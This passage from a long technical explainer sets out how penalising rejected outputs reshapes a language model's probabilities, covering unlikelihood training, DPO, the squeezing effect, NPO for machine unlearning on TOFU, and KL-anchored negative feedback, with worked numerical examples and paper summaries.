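The first term raises the probability of the chosen response y_w, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected response y_l. The weight α is between 0 and 1. The second term minimises the log-probability directly, so its gradient does not fade as the original penalty's gradient does. A failure of this baseline therefore does not show that the original penalty would have failed in the same way.

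Rafailov and colleagues first tested unlikelihood training on a simple task: continuing the opening words of an IMDb film review with positive sentiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and comparing each one with the others gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. They trained with α set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Every 100 steps, they measured how positive the reviews were and how far the model had moved from its starting point in KL divergence. DPO scored higher on sentiment than unlikelihood training and the other methods at every level of divergence.

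The unlikelihood baseline failed at summarising Reddit posts. In the two samples that Rafailov and colleagues published, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because it generally produced meaningless responses. They believe that unconstrained minimisation of likelihood was the cause, but they do not present this as a tested result.

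Other results in the same paper make the rejected term a plausible cause. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone improved the model little but did not make it produce gibberish. GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a model trained with DPO on the same kind of pairs to the reference summaries in about 61 per cent of comparisons. So the rejected summaries were usable as training data, at least under a loss that measures changes against a reference model and reduces the push on pairs the model already ranks correctly. However, *Rethinking DPO* finds that the rejected response can come to dominate DPO training too.

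Training on pairs does not prevent the failure, because the baseline loss does not ensure that probability taken from the rejected response goes to the chosen one. The loss can improve even as the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose α is 0.5 and an update cuts the probability of the chosen response by a factor of 10. The first term rises by 2.3. If the same update cuts the probability of the rejected response by a factor of 100,000, the second term falls by 5.8, so the total loss falls by 3.5. With a smaller α, the rejected response's probability must fall further to offset the rise in the first term, but the loss can still improve this way because log π(y_l|x) has no lower bound.

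It is less clear why the baseline remained usable for film reviews. Writing a positive review is an easier task, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failures to more complex problems. But the responses also came from different sources. The review pairs came from the same fine-tuned model that they went on to train, the summaries came from a different, similarly trained model, and the dialogue responses came from a large model whose identity they did not know. Because task difficulty and the source of the responses changed together, we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered more.

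### A student project with the opposite result

A student project from a 2025 Stanford course seems to contradict these findings. It reported that unlikelihood training on 8,000 preference samples beat DPO on 60,000. The project started with a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. The unlikelihood model beat this starting model in 87.9 per cent of comparisons, while the DPO model did so in about 75 per cent. Unlikelihood training on the full dataset followed by DPO raised the figure to 97.7 per cent.

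But the project did not replace DPO with unlikelihood training. It added a penalty to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α f(r) log(1 − π(y_gen|x))

The penalised response, y_gen, is the starting model's greedy-decoded answer to the prompt, not the rejected response from the dataset. The factor f(r) applies the penalty only when the model in training gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The result therefore concerns a penalty on text the model itself tends to write, combined with a paired loss. No person or classifier had judged that text to be bad, so the method assumes that a model that ranks a pair wrongly will also answer the prompt badly.

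The formula also uses the probability of the whole response, which would make the penalty negligible for an answer of ordinary length. The project elsewhere describes unlikelihood as a sum over tokens, so the training presumably used that form. With the full dataset, a version that directly minimised the log-probability of the same answers won 89.3 per cent of comparisons, and the unlikelihood version won 89.8 per cent. This suggests that the choice of responses to penalise mattered more than the form of the penalty.

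The evaluation is too weak to count against the earlier experiments. Every comparison relied on a single reward model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, to score both answers. The project acknowledges that the trained model may have learned a style that this reward model scores highly, and it calls for human evaluation and measures of perplexity and diversity. The trained model was also compared with its own starting model, whose answers the penalty had pushed down. The project is a course report without peer review, and its result would need replication with other judges and larger models.

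## Where the probability goes when one output is pushed down

When a gradient step lowers the probability of one output, the model's current probabilities determine which other outputs gain. Suppose a model gives five possible next tokens, A to E, probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The table shows the probabilities after a single gradient step of size 1 on the logits, with no likelihood loss. The step is large so that the changes are easy to see.

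| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Minimise log p of E | 0.696 | 0.204 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Unlikelihood penalty on E | 0.601 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Minimise log p of A | 0.454 | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Unlikelihood penalty on A | 0.382 | 0.422 | 0.135 | 0.049 | 0.012 |

Minimising the log-probability of E lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises each other logit by that token's own probability, so A's logit rises by 0.60 and B's by 0.25. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding to a logit multiplies that token's probability before normalisation. A's probability is multiplied by 1.82, B's by 1.28, C's by 1.11, D's by 1.04 and E's by 0.37. Softmax then divides each result by their sum, 1.57. Only A's probability rises, because only its factor is larger than 1.57.

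E had very little probability to lose, so it fell by less than 0.008, while A rose by 0.096. More than nine tenths of A's gain therefore came from B, C and D, which had not been penalised. If the step had removed E and rescaled the rest, A would have risen to only 0.606, and B, C and D would also have gained slightly.

The unlikelihood penalty on E moves the logits in the same direction but only about a hundredth as far, because its gradient is small when the unwanted token has low probability. B, C and D still lose probability, but less than 0.001 each.

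Pushing down A instead raises all four of the other tokens under either loss, and B, the most plausible alternative, gains the most. With log-probability minimisation, B receives about 77 per cent of the probability that A loses. With the unlikelihood penalty, which is stronger here because A is probable, B overtakes A, so greedy decoding would now pick B.

### Which tokens gain

The softmax derivatives give a simple rule for small steps. When a step pushes down token y, another token j gains probability only if:

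p_j > Σ_k p_k² − p_y

The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token. It measures how peaked the distribution is, and it is 0.434 in the example. The rule is the same for both losses because their gradients point in the same direction.

When the step pushes down E, the threshold is 0.424, and only A exceeds it. When the step pushes down A, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked or the unwanted token is less likely. In a flat distribution, the threshold is zero and all the other tokens gain equally.

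The most likely token can be the only one to gain probability even when the unwanted token is not rare. B is the model's second choice, and pushing it down raises only tokens with a probability above 0.184, which excludes C. One step of log-probability minimisation on B lowers it to 0.086 and raises A to 0.796, while C falls from 0.100 to 0.080. More than one token can also gain. If two tokens had probabilities of 0.40 each and the others had 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, pushing down the rarest would raise both of the most likely tokens.

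### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this pattern the squeezing effect. They analyse one gradient step that makes a chosen class less likely in a softmax classifier with fixed input features. They prove that the chosen class always loses probability and that the most probable of the other classes always gains. They also argue, as general trends rather than guarantees, that the remaining classes lose probability when the distribution is peaked and that the effect is stronger when the chosen class is already improbable.

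Ren and Sutherland illustrated the effect with a classifier of 50 classes. When all the classes had probabilities of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution in which a few classes between 5 and 11 were much more likely than the others. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, although they note that the effective step size may also have been larger.

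*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this small experiment. Two other papers derive related results for reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalising a token other than the most likely one raises the most likely token's logit the most. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that divides nearly all its probability among several strong candidates. If training penalises one of them, the probability it loses goes mainly to the others, much as B gains most when training pushes down A.

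Offline data makes squeezing more likely. People or other models often wrote the rejected responses, which may therefore contain many tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability. Log-probability minimisation pushes hardest on those tokens. The model's own samples contain more tokens to which it assigns high probability.

### Tests on language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and trained with DPO, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probability of many responses outside the training pairs, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and strings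 of shuffled words.

During DPO training, all these kinds of response became less probable, and so did the chosen responses. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most probable next token at each position in each chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses had raised their log-probability from about −130 to −90.

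The rise shows that the model's predictions became more peaked, as we would expect from squeezing. But it was measured on the most likely token after each stretch of human-approved text, so it does not show what the model would write by itself. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, but this experiment does not test that directly.

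A second result fits the account. They fine-tuned models on the chosen responses for zero, one or ten epochs, then ran DPO at the same learning rate. The longer the fine-tuning, the faster the tracked responses lost probability during DPO. Longer fine-tuning makes the model's predictions more peaked and can make the rejected responses less probable. Both changes should strengthen squeezing, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

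### Training on the rejected responses first

If squeezing is worst for improbable responses, making the rejected responses more probable before pushing them down should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-1.8B for two epochs on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model for two epochs on only the chosen responses.

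As expected, the remedy made the other responses lose probability more slowly during DPO and left the model's most likely tokens less dominant. To check whether the answers also improved, Ren and Sutherland had two language models compare answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each one preferred the answers from the model trained with the remedy.

| DPO training | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
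|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 epochs | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 epochs | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 epochs | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model that had also learned from the rejected responses was slightly worse, as expected. After DPO it was better, although after two epochs Claude preferred it by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The comparisons left out degenerate answers, which Ren and Sutherland found less common with this extra training, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

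This is the most direct evidence that squeezing harms the quality of a model's answers, but it is not conclusive. The remedy also doubled the number of responses the model learned from, and there was no comparison model trained on a second set of good responses, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training text.

The remedy also suits some data better than others. Ren and Sutherland note that even the rejected responses in these datasets were reasonably good. If the rejected responses were toxic or contained wrong solutions, the first stage would teach the model faults that the second stage had to remove. Ren and Sutherland did not test that case.

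Other proposed remedies weaken the push instead. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the gradient when the unwanted response is already extremely improbable, much as the unlikelihood penalty does for single tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, also traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. It argues that the problem is the unregulated push on these responses, not preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a different remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where small changes do not raise the loss much. It gives conditions under which this method reduces squeezing.

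### Several unwanted tokens at the same position

Jiang and colleagues showed that penalising one token can push up another penalised token. They also found that the token-level penalty by itself raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, which are neither the correct next token nor negatives.

A token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. In the five-token example, penalizing E raises the logits of B, C and D, but their probabilities fall because A's logit rises more. Penalizing A makes the irrelevant tokens more probable, including E, which may be gibberish and rises from 0.010 to 0.012. This side effect therefore matters mainly when the penalized token is probable.

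The same example shows that a penalised token can gain probability. When the unlikelihood penalty falls on both A and B, B's own penalty lowers its logit by 0.25, but the penalty on A raises it by 0.375. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.468, 0.330, 0.140, 0.050 and 0.012, so B has gone from 0.25 to 0.33. If B is also wrong, the step has moved some probability from one wrong token to another.

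Jiang and colleagues also found a case where unlikelihood training made a model's predictions less peaked. They averaged the model's probabilities over ten generated passages. A model trained only with the likelihood loss repeated itself heavily and gave its next word more and more probability as a passage went on. After token-level and then sequence-level unlikelihood training, the words it chose later in the passage were barely more probable than the alternatives.

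They attribute this to the sequence-level penalty. Greedy decoding had picked the penalised words because the model gave them the highest probability, so the penalty resembled pushing down A rather than E. It flattened the distribution instead of squeezing it. This was not always an improvement, since a model can easily choose an ungrammatical word when no word is clearly the most likely.

### Sharpening around the wrong answer

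Squeezing sharpens the distribution in the narrow sense that it concentrates probability on the token that was already most probable. This improves the model only if that token is correct. If A is correct, pushing down E raises the chance of a correct choice from 60 to 69.6 per cent. If B is correct, the same step lowers that chance from 25 to 20.4 per cent and makes A 3.4 times as probable as B, up from 2.4 times. Rejecting E is equally valid in both cases, so it provides no information about whether A or B is correct.

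This explains how training can remove a rare error and still make the model's typical answers worse. A developer who collects rejected responses from another source may mostly be penalising errors that their model was unlikely to make. If the model's usual answer contains a different error, the training can make that error more likely.

Experiments with mathematics problems show that a training update can make correct answers either more or less probable. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) examines GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The researchers updated a model once with GRPO on a single question, measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question. For many questions, the correct answers became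 less probable.

They repeated the test without pushing down wrong answers, and the correct answers to some questions did worse than they did with the push. They suggest that the push may have squeezed probability toward correct answers the model already favoured, or that some of the individual pushes may have helped the correct answers directly. Either way, pushing down wrong answers can be useful when the model's own preferences are good.

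Researchers also disagree about the long-term effect of pushing outputs down in reinforcement learning. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it speeds up an irreversible collapse onto a few responses, because the most probable alternatives receive the largest increases. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also observes that the logits of other tokens rise in proportion to their probability, but describes the result as a gentle redistribution of probability to other plausible candidates.

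The five-token example fits both descriptions. Pushing down A spreads probability to several alternatives, while pushing down B or E concentrates it on A. The proportional rise in the logits is the same in each case, so it cannot settle the disagreement by itself. The outcome depends on which tokens training penalises and how probable they are at the time.

The calculation also treats each token's logit as something training can change independently, which isn't true of real models. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument to whole responses by treating them as options in one very large softmax. But a language model has no separate score for each response, so pushing one response up or down also changes the logits of similar responses. Ren and Sutherland observed this in experiments where rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of the chosen ones, although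 neither set of rewordings was in the training data.

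## Why the push does not stop, and how a reference model limits it

Log π(y) has no lowest value, so training that minimises it has no natural end. In the earlier example of a 100-token response, cutting each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005 lowers the log-probability from about −69 to about −530, and the model will in practice never write that response again. Another hundredfold cut per token lowers the loss by a further 460, but users could not notice the difference.

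This matters more because the model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so the push also affects other responses. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how the push continues in a simple classifier, where the logit of each class is the product θ_l · x of a weight vector θ_l and the input features x. Once the unwanted class has a probability near zero, the gradient of log p with respect to θ_l stays close to x, however rare the class becomes. Each step of size η therefore subtracts about ηx from θ_l. For a different input x′, the same step changes the logit of that class by about −η x · x′. If x · x′ is half as large as x · x, the logit for x′ falls half as fast as the logit for x, and it keeps falling without limit even if the class is the right answer for x′.

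### Gradient ascent in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training texts from a model, such as those containing private details or copyrighted passages. Retraining the model without those texts would be ideal but usually costs too much, so developers instead fine-tune it on the texts it should forget, called the forget set. Some methods also use a retain set of texts the model should still know. The simplest methods train only on the forget set, so they show most clearly what this training does by itself.

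The simplest of these is gradient ascent, which minimises the average of log π(y|x) over the forget set. Ordinary training made these texts probable by lowering −log π(y|x), so raising it again should approximately undo that training. But the loss doesn't indicate when the model has reached the state it would have been in if it had not been trained on the texts.

The model has usually memorised the forget set, so the first updates push down probable tokens, like A in the five-token example. As training continues, these tokens become improbable, like E, and the squeezing effect grows stronger.

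Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. The authors do not exist, so a model can know about them only from fine-tuning. The researchers used a Llama-2-7B-chat model fine-tuned on all 200 authors and tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They measured two things:

- Model utility combines the model's performance on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general knowledge.
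- Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one that never trained on the forgotten authors. For each question, the benchmark compares the probabilities of wrong and correct answers, and a statistical test checks whether the two models' results have the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value of this test.

Zhang and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is lenient because meeting it means only that the test did not detect a difference, but a model can fail it by forgetting too much as well as too little.

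Under gradient ascent, forget quality rose briefly and then fell, while utility quickly dropped to zero. The model moved far from its starting point in KL divergence and began to write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step when the model had to forget two authors, and it never reached 0.05 when the model had to forget 10 or 20. Adding the likelihood loss on the retain set did not prevent the later decline. Developers can stop training early, but the best stopping point varied across tasks without a clear pattern.

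### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but reduces the push as a response becomes less likely than it was before training. Zhang and colleagues obtained its loss by removing the chosen response from the DPO loss. For a response y, let r be the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning:

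r = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive number that controls how quickly the push fades. Since r^β is never negative, the loss cannot fall below zero.

To find the gradient, differentiate the logarithm and then r^β. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of log r is the same as the gradient of log π(y|x):

∇L_NPO = (2/β) · [β r^β / (1 + r^β)] · ∇log r = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · ∇log π(y|x)

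Gradient ascent has the gradient ∇log π(y|x), so NPO differs only by the factor in brackets. At the start of training, r and the factor are both 1, so the first NPO update is identical to a gradient ascent update. The table shows how the factor changes as the response loses probability.

| log r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
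| −30 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| −100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |

When β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed r, so the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss minus the constant (2/β) log 2 approaches log r, which differs from the gradient ascent loss, log π(y|x), only by a term that training cannot change.

The unlikelihood penalty also fades, but it depends on the absolute probability of each token, whereas NPO depends on how much the probability of the whole response has changed. If each token in a 100-token response falls from a probability of 0.5 to 0.37, the log-ratio for the whole response is already about −30, which is a very large change. NPO therefore slows down on long responses while their individual tokens are still fairly likely.

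Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the starting model more slowly than gradient ascent in logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input features and that the examples overlap very little. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the initial parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The logarithm has no upper limit, so NPO slows the drift but does not stop it.

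As a simplified example, suppose each full-strength update lowers the log-probability of a response by 1. After 100 updates, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100 and NPO with β = 0.1 by about 29. After 10,000 updates, the figures are 10,000 and about 76. A real language model will not follow these numbers exactly, because its parameters interact, but NPO multiplies its gradient by the same factor.

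### NPO on the fictitious authors

On TOFU, versions of NPO were the only methods to reach a forget quality above 0.05 when the model had to forget 10 authors. With 20 authors, only NPO combined with the retain loss passed that threshold while preserving most of the model's utility. Under this combined method, the model's KL divergence from the initial model levelled off at a moderate value, but under gradient ascent it grew explosively. Zhang and colleagues also found that the combined method gave fluent but wrong answers about forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions.

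They then enlarged the forget set. Only the combined method passed the threshold with 20 and 30 per cent of the authors. With 50 per cent, its forget quality was about 0.001 at the standard weights, but exceeded 0.05 when they raised the retain loss weight to 5. With 90 per cent, a weight of 12 was enough. Model utility exceeded 0.55 in both runs with the higher weights.

The retain loss therefore contributed much of the improvement on the harder tasks, in forgetting as well as utility. In the task with 20 authors, raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased forget quality, but raising it further to 5 lowered forget quality. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. As with unlikelihood training, the best results came from combining the penalty with likelihood training on good text. But training on good text did not by itself make gradient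 ascent stable, so the fading factor also mattered.

The main comparison shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, because finding that epoch requires a retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning will not normally have. It especially favors gradient ascent, whose results declined sharply after the peak, while NPO's stayed near theirs.

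### Self-generated responses as anchors

Unlearning can succeed even if the model gives a wrong answer, because a model that never saw the forgotten text would also be wrong. Training from human judgements has a harder goal, since the model should replace a harmful answer with a good one. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), which compares each rejected response with several responses the model generates itself.

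Duan and colleagues chose this approach because they found that many of the preferred responses in human datasets were barely less harmful than the rejected ones. Their method discards the human-preferred responses. With a single reference model, as in their experiments, its loss is:

L_D2O = −log σ( (β/K) Σ_i log[π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)] − α log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

- y_l is the human-rejected response.
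- y_1 to y_K are the model's own responses, which serve as anchors.
- α and β are weights, both 0.1 in the experiments, and K was 11.
- σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The first term measures how much more likely the model's own responses have become on average, and the second measures this for the rejected response. The loss falls as the gap between them grows, and the push fades once the gap is large. Averaging over several responses reduces the influence of any harmful one.

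The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, with rejected responses to about 14,000 prompts. Reward models scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on rejected responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
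| D2O without the model's own responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human preference pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Without the model's own responses, D2O has the same loss as NPO, apart from a constant factor. That version reduced harmfulness far more than gradient ascent and performed about as well as DPO on the same number of human-labelled pairs. Adding the model's own responses produced a much larger gain. D2O also had lower harmfulness than DPO on the full dataset, which had 23 times as many human labels. However, helpfulness remained below the original Alpaca's in every version.

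Duan and colleagues cite the gradient ascent result as an example of catastrophic unlearning, but the numbers do not clearly support this. The model scored 38.63 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 38.61 for Alpaca, and its harmfulness and helpfulness barely changed. It looks more like a model that learned little than one that collapsed. The low win rate may partly reflect ties, since another version of D2O won only 21.8 per cent of comparisons but was at least as good as Alpaca in 80.2 per cent.

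That other version shows how much the anchors matter. The model normally wrote its own responses with extra instructions, including moral ones, that encouraged varied and less harmful answers. Without these instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, close to Alpaca's 1.36. The instructions supplied much of the information about what a good answer looks like, so although the method needs no human-approved responses, it needs anchors better than what the model writes by default.

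### An explicit KL term

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive a different safeguard. They start from the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by the chance that it is acceptable. If a reviewer certainly rejects a response, its probability becomes zero and the others keep their proportions, which gives the rescaled distribution of the four-response example. Training toward that distribution using only rejected samples gives the loss:

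L = E_rejected[log π(y|x)] + β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is the gradient ascent loss. The second is the KL divergence defined earlier with the two models swapped, so it weights each difference by the reference model's probabilities. It becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the reference model can produce, so it protects every response that does not appear in the first term.

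The four-response example, in which the reviewer rejects only the bad response, shows how large β must be. Apart from a constant, the loss is:

(1 − 0.50β) log π(bad) − β [0.30 log π(good) + 0.15 log π(mediocre) + 0.05 log π(gibberish)]

With β = 2, the first term disappears and the minimum is exactly the rescaled distribution, with 0.60, 0, 0.30 and 0.10 for the good, bad, mediocre and gibberish responses. With β = 4, the minimum is 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.07, so the bad response becomes less likely but does not disappear. With β below 2, the loss has no lowest value, and the push on the bad response again never stops. For the loss to have a lowest value, β must be at least 1 divided by the share of the reference model's responses that the reviewer rejects.

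This calculation assumes that the rejected responses come from the reference model. The KL term protects each response in proportion to its probability under that model, while the first term pushes it down in proportion to its frequency in the data. If another model wrote a response that the reference model would almost never produce, no practical value of β will balance the two terms. The guarantee can therefore fail on offline data even when the loss includes a KL term.

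In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, Abdolmaleki and colleagues labelled the best two of four sampled actions as accepted and the other two as rejected. Training on the rejected actions alone needed β above 1 and worked well with β = 2, the value the formula gives when half the samples are rejected. Without the KL term, it could collapse quickly. Training on accepted actions worked with every value of β they tried, including zero.

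They also ran tests with offline data from a robot stacking objects. They labelled each action in the first 40,000 of 140,000 recorded episodes as better or worse than expected. The robot learned from different combinations of these labels and plain imitation, which copies all the recorded actions.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
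| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

This is strong evidence that fixed negative data can help when training also keeps the model close to a broad set of examples. But the researchers note that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, with many bad episodes and few labelled good ones. Imitation also gave the robot many good actions to use instead, so the improvement did not come from the rejected actions alone.

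In the language experiment, Gemma 2B trained on four of its own responses to each prompt, ranked by a reward model. It could learn from the lower two alone if β was large enough, but it learned faster from all four. The responses were sampled from the model as it trained, so the experiment does not show that a fixed collection of rejected text would work as well.

### Later unlearning evaluations

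Gradient ascent and NPO are still standard baselines. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares against both, and also against a version that combines NPO with reinforcement learning on other tasks to preserve the agent's ability. In broader evaluations, NPO does better than gradient ascent but much worse than some newer methods.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. The privacy score in the table comes from attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. A low score means the model is easy to distinguish from one that never saw the text. A higher forgetting score means the model retains less knowledge.

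| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Unlike gradient ascent, NPO preserved nearly all of the model's utility. But it went past the retrained model's level of forgetting, as we might expect from a push that fades without stopping. Its overall score is low mainly because its privacy score is low, and the overall score is a harmonic mean, which one low value can pull down sharply. Dorna and colleagues warn that other scoring schemes produce very different rankings.

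SimNPO, the best method in this comparison, has no reference model. It replaces the ratio r with the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin, often zero. The push fades as the average token becomes improbable, whatever its probability was before training, so a reference model is not the only way to limit the push. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that models trained with SimNPO often moved far from the original model and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss. The two evaluations disagree on how well SimNPO preserves the original model's behavior, which is what a reference model should protect, so SimNPO's success may depend on the task and on tuning.

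### The missing destination

Slowing the push does not control where the probability goes. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained to forget 10 per cent of TOFU. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating "always". The standard measures scored this as perfect forgetting because the answer shared nothing with the original answer.

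After NPO, the answers were readable but could still reveal the fact. Asked what language an author usually writes in, the original model said that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. The NPO model said that she mainly writes in English, even though the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to squeezing, in which probability moves to other answers the model already favours, often rewordings of the same fact. Their remedy also pushes down the model's own most confident answers, and they report better results than NPO on several benchmarks.

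*ReLearn* (2025) describes two stages that fit both examples. In a Llama 2 model, pushing down the top token first promoted the next most likely one, which could also reveal the sensitive information. NPO stopped at this stage, but gradient ascent went on to push down the other likely tokens until the probability was spread over random ones. A slower push may thus leave the model at a better stage of the same process.

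*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found signs on TOFU that NPO moves a model toward a stable target, even though the loss does not specify one. The model's existing knowledge probably supplies that target, which would explain why its answers stay fluent and sometimes restate the fact it was trained to forget.

Giving the model an explicit target causes other problems. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" about authors they were meant to forget also gave that answer to common-sense questions. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) instead pairs each unwanted answer with an alternative answer to the same question, because negative feedback alone can make a model produce nonsense. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, this method and NPO had the same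 overall score, 0.15, and equally low privacy scores.

A reference model does not solve the problem if it only controls the strength of the push, as the four-response example shows. Suppose NPO with β = 0.1 reduces the bad response from 0.50 to 0.05. The loss falls from 13.9 to 11.7 whether the freed probability raises the good response to 0.75 or gibberish to 0.50, because the loss depends only on the bad response. The KL term used by Abdolmaleki and colleagues does distinguish these outcomes. It equals 1.04 if the freed probability goes to gibberish, 0.88 if it goes to the good response and 0.83 if the three remaining responses share it in their old proportions. The term favours rescaling over moving all the freed probability to the good response because the reference model supplies only the old probabilities, not a ranking of the remaining responses by quality.

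## Damage to ordinary language in rejected text

Training against a rejected response lowers the probability of every token in it, including commas, articles and correct steps, even if the only fault is a few words or a single wrong step.

A wrong mathematical solution can contain many correct steps. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians checked 200 solutions to competition problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 step by step. They marked 58 per cent of the 1,860 steps correct, even though they also counted a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. If a developer used the other 68 as rejected responses, training would push down many correct steps.

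Errors tended to appear after a few correct steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, which trains only on the first wrong step and a correct replacement for it. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) keeps the correct opening of a solution and samples the rest at a higher temperature, which makes later errors more likely. Finding the error in an existing solution is harder. The checks for *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work, and the weaker automatic checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

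*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some tokens in good responses more credit than others, but deliberately applies the same penalty to every token of a bad response. But a uniform score can still leave an error unpenalised. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a database query selects one wrong column. Because all the tokens share one score, credit from other rewards outweighs the penalty, and training rewards the whole query, including the wrong column.

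### A comma with a probability of 0.99

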